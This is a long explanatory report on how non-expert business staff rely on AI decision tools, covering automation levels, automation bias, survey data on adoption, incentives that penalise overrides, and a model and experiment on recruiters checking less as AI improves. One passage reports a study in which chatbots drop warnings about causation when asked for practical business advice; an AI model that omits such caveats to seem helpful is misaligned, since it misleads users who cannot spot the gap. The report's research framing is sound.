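# AI support for non-expert business decisions: interfaces, human judgement and over-delegation

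## What the tools do and how reliance on them goes wrong

AI decision tools in business are software that recommends, ranks, pre-selects or carries out choices that an employee or owner would otherwise make alone, such as how much stock to buy or whether to grant a loan. Many users are non-experts, meaning that they lack specialist training in the decision, in how the tool works, or in both. Researchers repeatedly find that these users sometimes follow the tool when it is wrong and sometimes overrule it when it is right.

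In 2019, researchers put ordering software into about 20 stores of a convenience store chain in mainland China. Each store stocks about 1,000 items and sells just under 3,000 yuan of goods a day. Many managers in this trade never went to university or even finished high school, according to Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*. The software checks the stock, forecasts demand from a moving average of past sales (a very simple form of AI) and fills in a recommended quantity, which the manager can accept, change or postpone. *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared these stores with others in the chain that carried on as before. Daily ordering time fell by 36.5%, and service levels, a measure of how well the stock meets demand, improved by 2.9% without extra inventory. Managers still changed orders. For instance, they bought more drinks in a heatwave,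 because the software did not use weather forecasts.

### From a stock report to an automatic order

The same order could reach that manager in several forms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual way to rank them. It separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A ten-level scale covers the last two. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts alone and reports less and less.

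The lightest form of support only provides information. Shopify, a retail software company, distinguishes between an alert that notifies a person that stock is low and automation that drafts a purchase order and routes it for approval. With an alert, the manager still decides whether to order, how much and when. A list of items to reorder goes a little further. Sage Intacct's *Replenishment overview* describes one that the user filters by product line, warehouse or vendor before selecting items and editing the details. If the software also ranks the list by urgency, the manager still chooses the items and amounts but starts at the top. If an item is missing from the list, somebody has to remember it.

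With a single recommendation ("order 24 bottles of iced tea"), the manager judges one number and types it in. With a pre-filled default, the 24 is already in the box. The Chinese chain's software uses pre-filled defaults, as does software from Afresh, a vendor of grocery ordering tools. Both forms sit at level 4, since each suggests one option and waits, but they are quite different for someone with hundreds of lines to get through, because a default takes effort only to change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work.

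With an approval prompt, the whole purchase order arrives complete and the manager says yes or no. The question of quantity has mostly gone. (AI agents, systems that take actions in other software, ask for permission in the same way.)

The last form is automatic action with exceptions. A sample screen in Algonomy's *OrderRight with Hyperlocal Precision* (2026), a vendor's brochure, shows 128 orders due that day, of which 85 need the user's attention. The manager decides only about those 85 unless he or she goes looking for the others. Stores can come to work this way without formally deciding to. Upshop's *Store Replenishment Designed for Operational Leaders* advertises that staff may review orders but that many grocers come to let them run with minimal intervention. Mistakes can then spread widely before anyone intervenes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall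 pricing software that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

One shop can use several levels of automation at once, with automatic orders for bottled water and suggestions for boxed lunches. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions of the levels more seriously than he expected.

Some tools arrange a decision among several people. For example, an order above a spending limit might go from the store manager to an area manager and then to a buyer. The software sets the route and what each person sees, and each person decides only whether to pass the order on, change it or send it back. The area manager may well assume that the store manager checked the order, when the store manager only clicked through a default. Scheduling and staffing tools instead issue a central plan that local managers adjust. *Discretion in Automated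 Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of grocery ordering, cites a large retail bank where local managers overrode a central capacity plan because they knew how sensitive their own customers were to waiting. In such a case, branch managers are left to decide where the plan does not fit their branch.

### Two ways of not being an expert

A new store manager who has never ordered boxed lunches would probably notice a recommendation of 240 instead of 24, but might well miss one of 34. Someone untrained in the decision has no estimate of their own to compare with the number, so a moderate error looks just like a correct answer. In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's predictions. Even among these specialists, those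 with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Medicine is very different from shopkeeping, but there is no obvious reason why this pattern would disappear among people with even less training.

The other kind of non-expert knows the trade but not the software. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes an upmarket European supermarket chain where staff confirm or change proposed orders for packaged meat and ready-made meals without knowing how the forecasting algorithms work. When an item sells out, the sales record understates demand, because customers who found an empty shelf bought nothing. Modern forecasting methods estimate those lost sales and may propose a larger order. An employee who reads sales as demand finds the proposal excessive and cuts it. Experience does not help much with this mistake, because staff cannot see the lost sales. Staff cut about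 15% of proposals when the item had not recently sold out and about 21% when it had, and cuts made after a stockout were more likely than other cuts to lead to a stockout.

Chatbots can leave out warnings about causation when people ask them for practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on six business scenarios in which two things rose or fell together but the data could not show that one caused the other. When the question was framed as academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal verdict in 92 to 100% of responses. When they were asked for practical advice on the same figures, they did so in only 7 to 18%. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71 to 100% of cases. A business owner untrained in statistics and AI will not notice that the warning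 is missing, or know that one more question would probably have produced it.

### Following, overriding and the agreement rate

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of error. The store manager commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as by confirming 40 boxed lunches for a day when the offices next door are closed. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, the freezer has failed, but the screen lists no exception and nobody orders replacements. Once they had the software, most managers in the Chinese chain chose to place orders from home or on their commute. This is convenient, but they then order without looking at the shelves, where they might have noticed a problem the software missed.

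Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a tool's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. One explanation is that people dislike depending on a process they cannot inspect. But aversion is not universal. Xu expected the store managers to resist software that might replace them, but Chong reports that they liked it because it freed them for other work.

The same person can show both tendencies, possibly when each does the most harm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a seminar abstract by one of the convenience-store researchers, describes managers who departed from the algorithm most when it was precise and followed it most when it was imprecise, perhaps because hard forecasting problems made them less sure of themselves. The 2025 paper's abstract does not repeat this finding, so the finding is best treated as a hypothesis.

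A company wants appropriate reliance, which Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Reliance is a behaviour and can occur without trust, which is an attitude. For example, a manager in a hurry may follow a tool that he or she does not trust.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, lay out the possibilities for yes-or-no decisions. In the shop, take the question of whether to reorder an item today:

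| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager follows** | Right decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| **Manager overrides** | Wrong decision (under-reliance) | Right decision |

Suppose that the tool is right on 7 items out of 10 and the manager follows it on 7 out of 10. The agreement rate is 70% whichever three items the manager overrides, but the number of right decisions varies. If the manager overrides only the three wrong recommendations, all ten decisions are right. If all three overrides fall on correct advice, the manager follows four good recommendations and three bad ones, and only four decisions are right. A manager who picks the three overrides at random gets 58% right on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is worse than the 70% from always following the tool.

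The gap between the final accuracy and the tool's own accuracy has a simple form:

final accuracy − tool accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

with each term as a share of all decisions. So the manager adds something only if more than half of the overrides are right. Full agreement, meanwhile, guarantees that the manager adds nothing to accuracy, and whether that is a failure depends on whether he or she could have spotted the three errors. (Quantities are messier than yes-or-no decisions, because someone who overrides a wrong number can land on another wrong number.)

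Staff at the European supermarkets confirmed 8,925 of 11,343 proposals (79%), but that rate alone could reflect careful review or hardly any. Only data on later stockouts showed that one group of overrides, the cuts made after an item had sold out, did harm.

Agreement is also not evidence of influence when the person would have chosen the same thing anyway, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Researchers can address this by recording the person's own answer before showing the tool's. They can then separately measure how often people who were right at first reject wrong advice, and how often people who were wrong at first switch to right advice. Ideally, both shares are 100%. Schoeffer and colleagues object that most workplaces have no such first answer, and that people may stick to a first answer just because they gave it. A shop that asked for one on every item would also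 lose much of the time the software saves, so trying it on a sample of orders seems more practical.

How often people over-rely or under-rely on AI also varies with the role the AI is given. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports an experiment in which casting the AI as a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. When the AI performed well, a direct recommendation produced the least under-reliance.

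### Authority on paper

In all the forms short of automatic action, the manager makes the final decision, but this can give them little control. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final choice after software has selected and ranked the options. Bader provides no measurements, but the same thing can easily happen in the shop. On the screen with 128 orders, the manager may be allowed to change the 43 that the software did not flag but have little reason to open them.

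Over-delegation means leaving more of a decision to the tool than its reliability and the stakes justify. A company can over-delegate through its choice of interface, even if every employee carefully reviews everything the interface shows them.

People may also follow a default because departing from it is personally risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their examples are a judge who fears the consequences of releasing a defendant against a high-risk score and a doctor who hesitates to skip a recommended test, but the idea also applies to a shop ordering boxed lunches. Suppose a small order loses the shop 60 yuan of profit if demand is strong, and a large order wastes 40 yuan of food if demand is weak. The large order is then the better choice if the chance of weak demand is below 60/(60 + 40), or 60%.

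Now the software recommends the small order. The manager expects a reprimand that feels as bad as losing 50 yuan if they order large against the advice and the food spoils. The threshold drops to 60/(60 + 40 + 50), or 40%. A manager who has heard about an event at a nearby office might put the chance of weak demand at 50%, even after taking the recommendation into account. The large order then has an expected cost to the shop of 20 yuan and the small one 30, but the manager still orders small. The news of the event is private information, meaning a fact the person knows that is not in the tool's data, and it has no effect on the order.

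The strength of this effect must depend on how the company treats people who override a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. Staff at the European supermarkets had fixed salaries, a bonus tied to the store's annual profit and no individual targets. They changed about a fifth of the proposals, so any penalty they felt evidently didn't stop them. Where the penalty is larger, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the recommendations themselves. The designer can reduce how often the tool gives advice that is risky for users to overrule, or withhold advice when the algorithm is least certain. Withholding advice loses some information but also removes the default, and in their model this can improve decisions overall. In the convenience store, it would mean leaving the quantity box empty for the items whose demand the moving average predicts worst, so that the manager fills in a number.

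## How businesses take up the tools: surveys and studies of managers

Estimates of how many businesses use AI run from about a fifth to about nine tenths. The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in member countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024. Stanford University's annual AI Index puts the figure at 88% of organisations, based on a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey.

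The OECD's figure is based on official surveys of firms, and each firm counts once regardless of size. Most firms are small, so the total is close to the rate for small firms (17.4%) and far from the rate for large ones (52.0%). According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, the European Union's survey covers firms with at least ten employees or self-employed people. Its questions cover technologies including text mining, speech recognition and machine learning for data analysis.

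McKinsey instead asked individuals about their employers. The survey had 1,993 participants in 105 countries, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. An organisation counted as using AI if the participant reported regular use in at least one business function, so a bank with 50,000 staff would count even if only its marketing department used a chatbot. In McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*, only 7% of respondents said their organisation had fully scaled AI. In the next edition, *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), 89% reported regular use in at least one function. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36% of that edition's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. It is safer to read these figures as shares of respondents than as shares of all organisations.

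Official figures also show AI use rising quickly. In Finland, 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points from a year before, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In the United States, the share rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Census Bureau data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are still much more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots averages up to October 2026 of 40.7% for American firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49. About 14% of retail businesses used AI in May 2026, compared with a national rate of 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

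### Why the figures diverge

A small change in a survey question can change the measured rate of AI adoption by more than a year of real growth does. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives the result for late October as 10%. In November the bureau asked about any business function instead, and the result was 17.3%. The two surveys were only weeks apart, so new users can account for hardly any of the increase. A shop that uses AI to write adverts might well have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

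Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether surveys count each firm equally or weight firms by employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI. In another, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and in the last, 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Much of this gap comes from the difference in weighting. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,000. If 15 of the small firms and the large one use AI, 16% of firms use it, but those firms employ 58% of the workers. Employment in the American economy is about as concentrated, since firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment.

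Who answers a survey may also affect the results. The survey behind the 78% asked senior executives, and Allen suggests that they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Employees can have a motive to hide it. Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI* describes a study of 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm. The study suggests that staff who conceal their use of ChatGPT may get better evaluations. Allen doubts that hidden use explains much of the gap, because executives already report so much use.

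How researchers find respondents can have an even larger effect. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) reports a second survey, of just over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms reached through online platforms, and describes the sample as non-representative. Of these firms, 61% used AI. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* compares this with the OECD's official data for 2025, in which 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized firms used AI.

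Estimates of the share of German businesses using AI in 2026 differ widely. The federal statistical office found 37%, up from 26% a year earlier, in Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Bitkom, the digital industry's trade association, found 57% in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). Bitkom gains if AI looks unavoidable, but that probably isn't the main reason its figure is higher than Destatis', because the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute, found 54.4%, according to The Munich Eye's *More Than Half of German Businesses Now Employ Artificial Intelligence*.

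Payment records don't depend on what people choose to report. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses data from businesses whose transactions pass through Ramp, a payments company. More than half of them paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, though the article applies this finding too broadly, to all businesses. Payment records also miss free chatbots and AI built into software a business already has, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

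### Drafting is easier to count than deciding

The share of firms using "AI" is not very informative for a convenience store that wants help with its orders. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) has the closest official data on what firms use AI for, based on about 117,000 responses to a special set of Census questions (a response rate of around 10%). Among businesses that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Sourcing, distribution and production, where stock orders presumably belong, were among the least common functions. Workers used generative AI mostly for writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%).

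Usage records show much the same. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, using a sample from six months after adoption that covered over 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. The main uses included writing, technical work, communication and pulling information together. These data do not depend on anyone's memory, but they cover only paying customers of one product, and all three researchers list an affiliation with OpenAI, which sells it.

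These surveys don't measure how often AI recommends or makes a decision. A firm that reports using AI for strategy might use it to pick the site of its next branch or to tidy up slides. The EU survey has a category that mentions decisions, but it combines "assisting in decision making" with workflow automation, so software that files invoices counts too. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* reports that 3% of firms used AI for this combined category in 2021, slightly more than for any other. By 2025 the most common use was analysing written language, at 11.8%, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Academic research has the same gap. Castellacci's *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of firms and found only four that recorded what the AI was used for.

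Official surveys may also undercount decision tools, because managers may not think of simple ones as AI. The ordering software in the Chinese convenience stores, for example, uses a moving average to make its forecasts.

In McKinsey's 2026 survey, half of the respondents who use AI in their own work said it helps them make better decisions. But 72% of the people asked this question were executives or senior managers, so the result is weak evidence about shop staff. Respondents were also judging their own decisions, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. Only 37% of respondents in the same survey credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. This result is easier to believe, because a consulting firm would presumably have preferred a higher figure.

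Executives reported even less effect in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

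Surveys like these are good evidence of what people do with AI, how far they trust it and what they plan, but respondents rarely know what would have happened without the tool, so their answers are poor evidence that decisions improved. The European supermarket staff who cut orders after a stockout, for instance, would probably have sincerely told a survey that their changes helped. Comparing firms does not solve the problem either. Bonney and colleagues find that firms with broader AI use also do better commercially, but that may be because thriving firms have more money to spend on AI.

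### Managers as gatekeepers

Executives may buy a tool, but the managers below them strongly influence whether a team uses it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on what changes these managers' minds. They registered their outcomes and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

In November 2025 the researchers recruited about 2,000 managers through Prolific, an online research panel. Half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and all supervised at least one employee. Each manager was randomly assigned to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, and another presented evidence that it can displace workers. The third, for the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies and their products.

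The managers then answered questions, mostly on five-point scales, and the researchers combined the answers into four indices. Two covered whether managers intended to adopt or expand AI in their teams and whether they would argue for it within the organisation. The other two covered how many staff they expected to have and whether they would argue for hiring or for layoffs.

The video about job losses lowered both AI indices by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. Expected staffing also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, so the managers became more cautious about both AI and staffing rather than planning to replace people with AI. Those who had been planning to hire became especially cautious about adopting AI. The managers' willingness to argue for hiring or layoffs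 hardly changed.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers can rule out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations on any index. Over 70% of these managers said beforehand that they liked AI, which left little room for persuasion. But among managers whose teams rarely used AI, the video raised willingness to argue for it by around 0.2 standard deviations.

Because the videos were assigned at random, the differences in answers are very likely real effects of the videos. It is unclear whether these effects would last, since the managers stated their intentions right after watching and didn't have to install or cancel anything. People on Prolific are also more comfortable with digital tools than most. The questions were about AI in general, whereas a store manager often gets ordering software from head office without being asked. The Chinese store managers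 liked their software even though it might have replaced them, so experience with a particular tool may well outweigh a general worry about AI.

### When agreeing with the tool pays better

Once a tool is in place, employees also have to consider how a supervisor will judge them for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess assumed a penalty for going against a recommendation and being wrong. An experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the German business schools Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin, suggests where such a penalty could come from.

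In a laboratory experiment described in ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, decision-makers received a recommendation from a model and either accepted it or used their own judgement to choose something else. A participant acting as manager then paid each decision-maker a bonus. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) reports that those who departed from the advice often got less, even when their own judgement had produced the better result. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* adds that the penalty was especially likely when the decision turned out badly. Decision-makers responded by relying on the AI too much.

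TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the penalty. The direction of the result is clear enough, but readers can't tell from the article how much money would change behaviour in a real company.

A made-up example shows how the mechanism works. Suppose that an area manager pays a store manager these bonuses, in yuan, for an order of boxed lunches:

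| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows the tool** | 100 | 60 |
| **Overrides the tool** | 90 | 20 |

The store manager has heard about an event next door, which gives the recommended order a 50% chance of a good result and a larger order a 70% chance. Following the tool brings an expected bonus of 80 yuan (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60), and overriding it brings 69 (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20). The manager therefore follows the tool, and the shop gets the order that is less likely to succeed. Overriding would bring the higher expected bonus only if the larger order's chance of a good result were above about 86%. If the bonus depended on the result alone, that threshold would be 50%.

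Effort makes the problem worse. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own, and finds that accepting can be rational simply because thinking takes effort. In the example, if working out a better order takes effort worth 10 yuan, even a store manager who is certain to be right ends up with 80 yuan, the same as from following the tool. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions to offset this effort, but a shop that paid it for every override would also reward staff for rejecting good advice.

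The area manager deserves some sympathy. If the tool is usually right, many overrides are mistakes, and someone who sees only spoiled lunches and an ignored recommendation cannot tell a sensible risk from a careless one. Paying someone less for an override that worked is harder to defend. In both cases, the penalty discourages the overrides that would have shown the area manager what the tool was missing.

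Kremer and his colleagues recommend giving supervisors ways to assess why staff override the default, and setting clear rules on when they may do so. In the shop, the store manager could type "event next door" beside the changed quantity, and the area manager could judge that reason before seeing how many lunches sold. The note would have to be very short, because a long form for every change would give managers another reason to accept the default.

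## Why people check less as the AI gets better: a model and its test on recruiters

Even a store manager with no area manager to please may stop checking a tool's recommendations, because checking takes effort and the tool is usually right. The more accurate the tool is, the less often a check finds a mistake. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) presents a model in which people check less as the AI gets better, and their decisions get worse as a result. It then tests the idea on professional recruiters.

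### The model

A recruiter has to decide whether to interview a candidate, who is good with probability p. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. How much the score reveals depends on the AI's precision, a. When a is 1, good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any score, so the score is worthless. As a rises, good candidates' scores bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. (Formally, good candidates' scores have density a·s^(a−1), and bad candidates' scores have density a·(1−s)^(a−1).)

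The recruiter sees the score and works out the chance that the candidate is good, using Bayes' rule:

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can now act on that probability or check the application carefully. Checking takes effort C and always shows whether the candidate is good. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, checking yields 1 − C for certain, while acting on the score yields, on average, the probability of being right. So the recruiter checks when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI.

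Dell'Acqua proves the result in general. As an example, suppose that half of the candidates are good (p = 0.5) and that a check costs a fifth of the value of a correct decision (C = 0.2). With a = 2, the formula reduces to P(good | s) = s, so the recruiter checks every candidate who scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Mistakes happen only outside that range. A good candidate scores below 0.2 with probability 0.2², or 4%, and a bad one scores above 0.8 with the same probability, so the recruiter and the AI together get 4% of decisions wrong.

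For other levels of precision, the recruiter stops checking below a score of t and above 1 − t, where

t = r / (1 + r) and r = (C / (1 − C))^(1/(a−1))

The joint error is t^a. The AI alone, deciding by whether the score is above one half, errs with probability 0.5^a.

| Precision | AI alone is right | Recruiter follows unchecked | Joint error | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
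| a = 2 | 75% | 40% | 4.0% | 0.84 |
| a = 5 | 97% | 94% | 1.2% | 0.98 |

Replacing the 65% AI with the 75% one nearly triples the joint error. Unchecked decisions are wrong less often (about 10% of the time, down from 14%), but there are four times as many of them. With the 97% AI, the recruiter checks almost nothing, but this causes little error. The joint error is highest, at about 4.4%, when the AI alone is right about 80% of the time.

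The recruiter is not being lazy or irrational here. Their payoff, meaning the chance of a correct decision minus the cost of any checking, rises at every step. The loss falls on a firm that wants accurate decisions and does not bear the cost of the checks. (A firm that pays by the hour does bear some of it, because checking takes paid time.)

### Paying people to keep checking

The firm could try to get people checking again by paying a bonus for accuracy, but this gets expensive. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. They call this a contracting paradox.

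Invented numbers for the convenience store show where the cost comes from. Checking an order takes effort worth 2 yuan to the manager and always catches a mistake, and head office pays a bonus for every order that turns out right. If the tool is right 75% of the time, a manager who never checks still earns the bonus on three quarters of orders. Checking adds only the remaining quarter, so the bonus has to be at least 8 yuan to cover the effort (2 ÷ 0.25). If the tool is right 98% of the time, the bonus has to be at least 100 yuan (2 ÷ 0.02), and head office pays it on nearly every order, including all those the tool got right without the manager's help.

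According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may reasonably delay adopting the AI, let it run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The firm would do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since staff could check only the tasks where it tends to fail.

### Checks that miss things

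The model's least realistic assumption, especially for non-experts, is that a check always reveals the truth. A new store manager who studies a recommendation for boxed lunches may still reach the wrong conclusion. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification and argues that the core tension would remain without it. As the AI improves, joint accuracy would still fall at first but end up higher than it started, following a J-shape instead of a U-shape.

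That is correct, but the change matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that a check gives the right answer only 90% or 80% of the time, at the same cost of 0.2. The person now checks only when the AI's answer is less likely to be right than 0.9 − 0.2 or 0.8 − 0.2. The joint errors become:

| AI alone is right | Check always right | Check right 90% of the time | Check right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
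| 50% (useless) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 65% | 1.4% | 13.3% | 25.2% |
| 75% | 4.0% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| 97% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 65% to 75% no longer does harm in either of the last two columns. For the person whose checks are right 80% of the time, results are worst with an AI that is right about 62% of the time, and every improvement beyond that helps. The danger now comes from a weak AI that is just good enough for people to skip checks that would have served them better. Under this model, then, a firm with inexpert staff has little reason to buy a worse tool.

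The result also requires a fairly even mix of good and bad candidates. If only one candidate in ten is good and a check costs 0.2, a recruiter with a useless AI rejects everybody without checking and is wrong 10% of the time. An AI with a = 2 gives some candidates a high enough score to be worth checking, so the recruiter starts to check and the joint error falls to about 4.9%. Much routine monitoring in business probably resembles this case, since most freezers are working and most invoices are genuine.

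In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter either checks fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead lets a worker choose how many minutes to spend looking for an error in an AI's draft, knowing that any search may miss it. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. A worker who correctly judges how often the AI errs then spends about 12 minutes checking if 10% of drafts contain an error, and about 4 minutes if 2% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore makes the work faster without reducing the share of drafts that go out with an error, until fewer than 0.85% of its drafts contain one and the worker stops checking altogether.

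This changes if the same worker over-trusts the AI. If they think it makes a tenth as many errors as it does, and still check a little, they save about 12 minutes per task but let through ten times as many errors. Counting the time somebody later spends on those errors, the worker's misjudgment adds 33.5 minutes per task. Under-trusting the AI by the same factor adds only about 7 minutes. Lijo also tested this in an experiment, but the reviewers were AI models, so the results are weak evidence about store managers.

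In Dell'Acqua's model, people who underestimate the AI check more often. The model assumes their checks are always right, so algorithm aversion can only improve their decisions. He points out that this leaves out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, who overrules it out of misplaced confidence. Such cases were common in his own experiment.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters on an online platform at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40. All had at least a year's experience in recruitment. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. They could earn a bonus of up to $20, depending on their accuracy.

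He built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate. Most studies of hiring lack this advantage because nobody finds out how the rejected candidates would have done.

He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of about 45. One group had no AI. The other three received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always. The 75% and 85% versions were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, while the near-perfect one passed on the true answers. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be. They judged four applications alone and then eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32 applications, when recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters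 who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

(Each AI group's figure is the no-AI average plus the effect Dell'Acqua estimates after adjusting for recruiters' characteristics.)

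Recruiters with the 75% AI made correct decisions one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The headline finding, that a worse AI led to better assessments, relies on a score weighted by confidence. A recruiter who is extremely confident scores 10 if right and 1 if wrong. On this scale the gap is 0.21 points (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which other factors the analysis adjusts for). Since the two groups were right about equally often, much of this gap may come from differences in confidence, which are of little use to an employer who only needs to know whom to interview.

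The difference in time is far clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which is a lot when the whole task takes 20 or 30 seconds. But they did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information.

Even this result fits the model only in part. In the model, people with no AI check the most, because they have nothing else to go on. In the experiment, recruiters with no AI spent 10 seconds less per application than those with the 75% AI, and about as long as those with the 85% AI. So the weaker AI made recruiters more careful than they would have been without it, perhaps because they had to compare its recommendation with their own view, while the better AI left them about as careful. The results for the near-perfect AI fit the model even less well.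 The model predicts that people would hardly check it, but recruiters who had it saved little more than a second per application and overruled it about 15% of the time, almost always wrongly.

The 53% figure for how often recruiters followed the 75% AI is also puzzling, and is probably best treated with caution. Recruiters apparently overrode this AI in 47% of cases and still finished about as accurate as it was, so right and wrong overrides must have nearly cancelled out, at 23% or 24% of all decisions each. But the AI was wrong in only about 25% of cases, so the recruiters would have had to catch roughly 95% of its mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who misjudge 28% of candidates on their own. The same calculation for the 85% AI implies that recruiters caught about half of its mistakes, which is more plausible.

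### Experience, and what effort is worth without it

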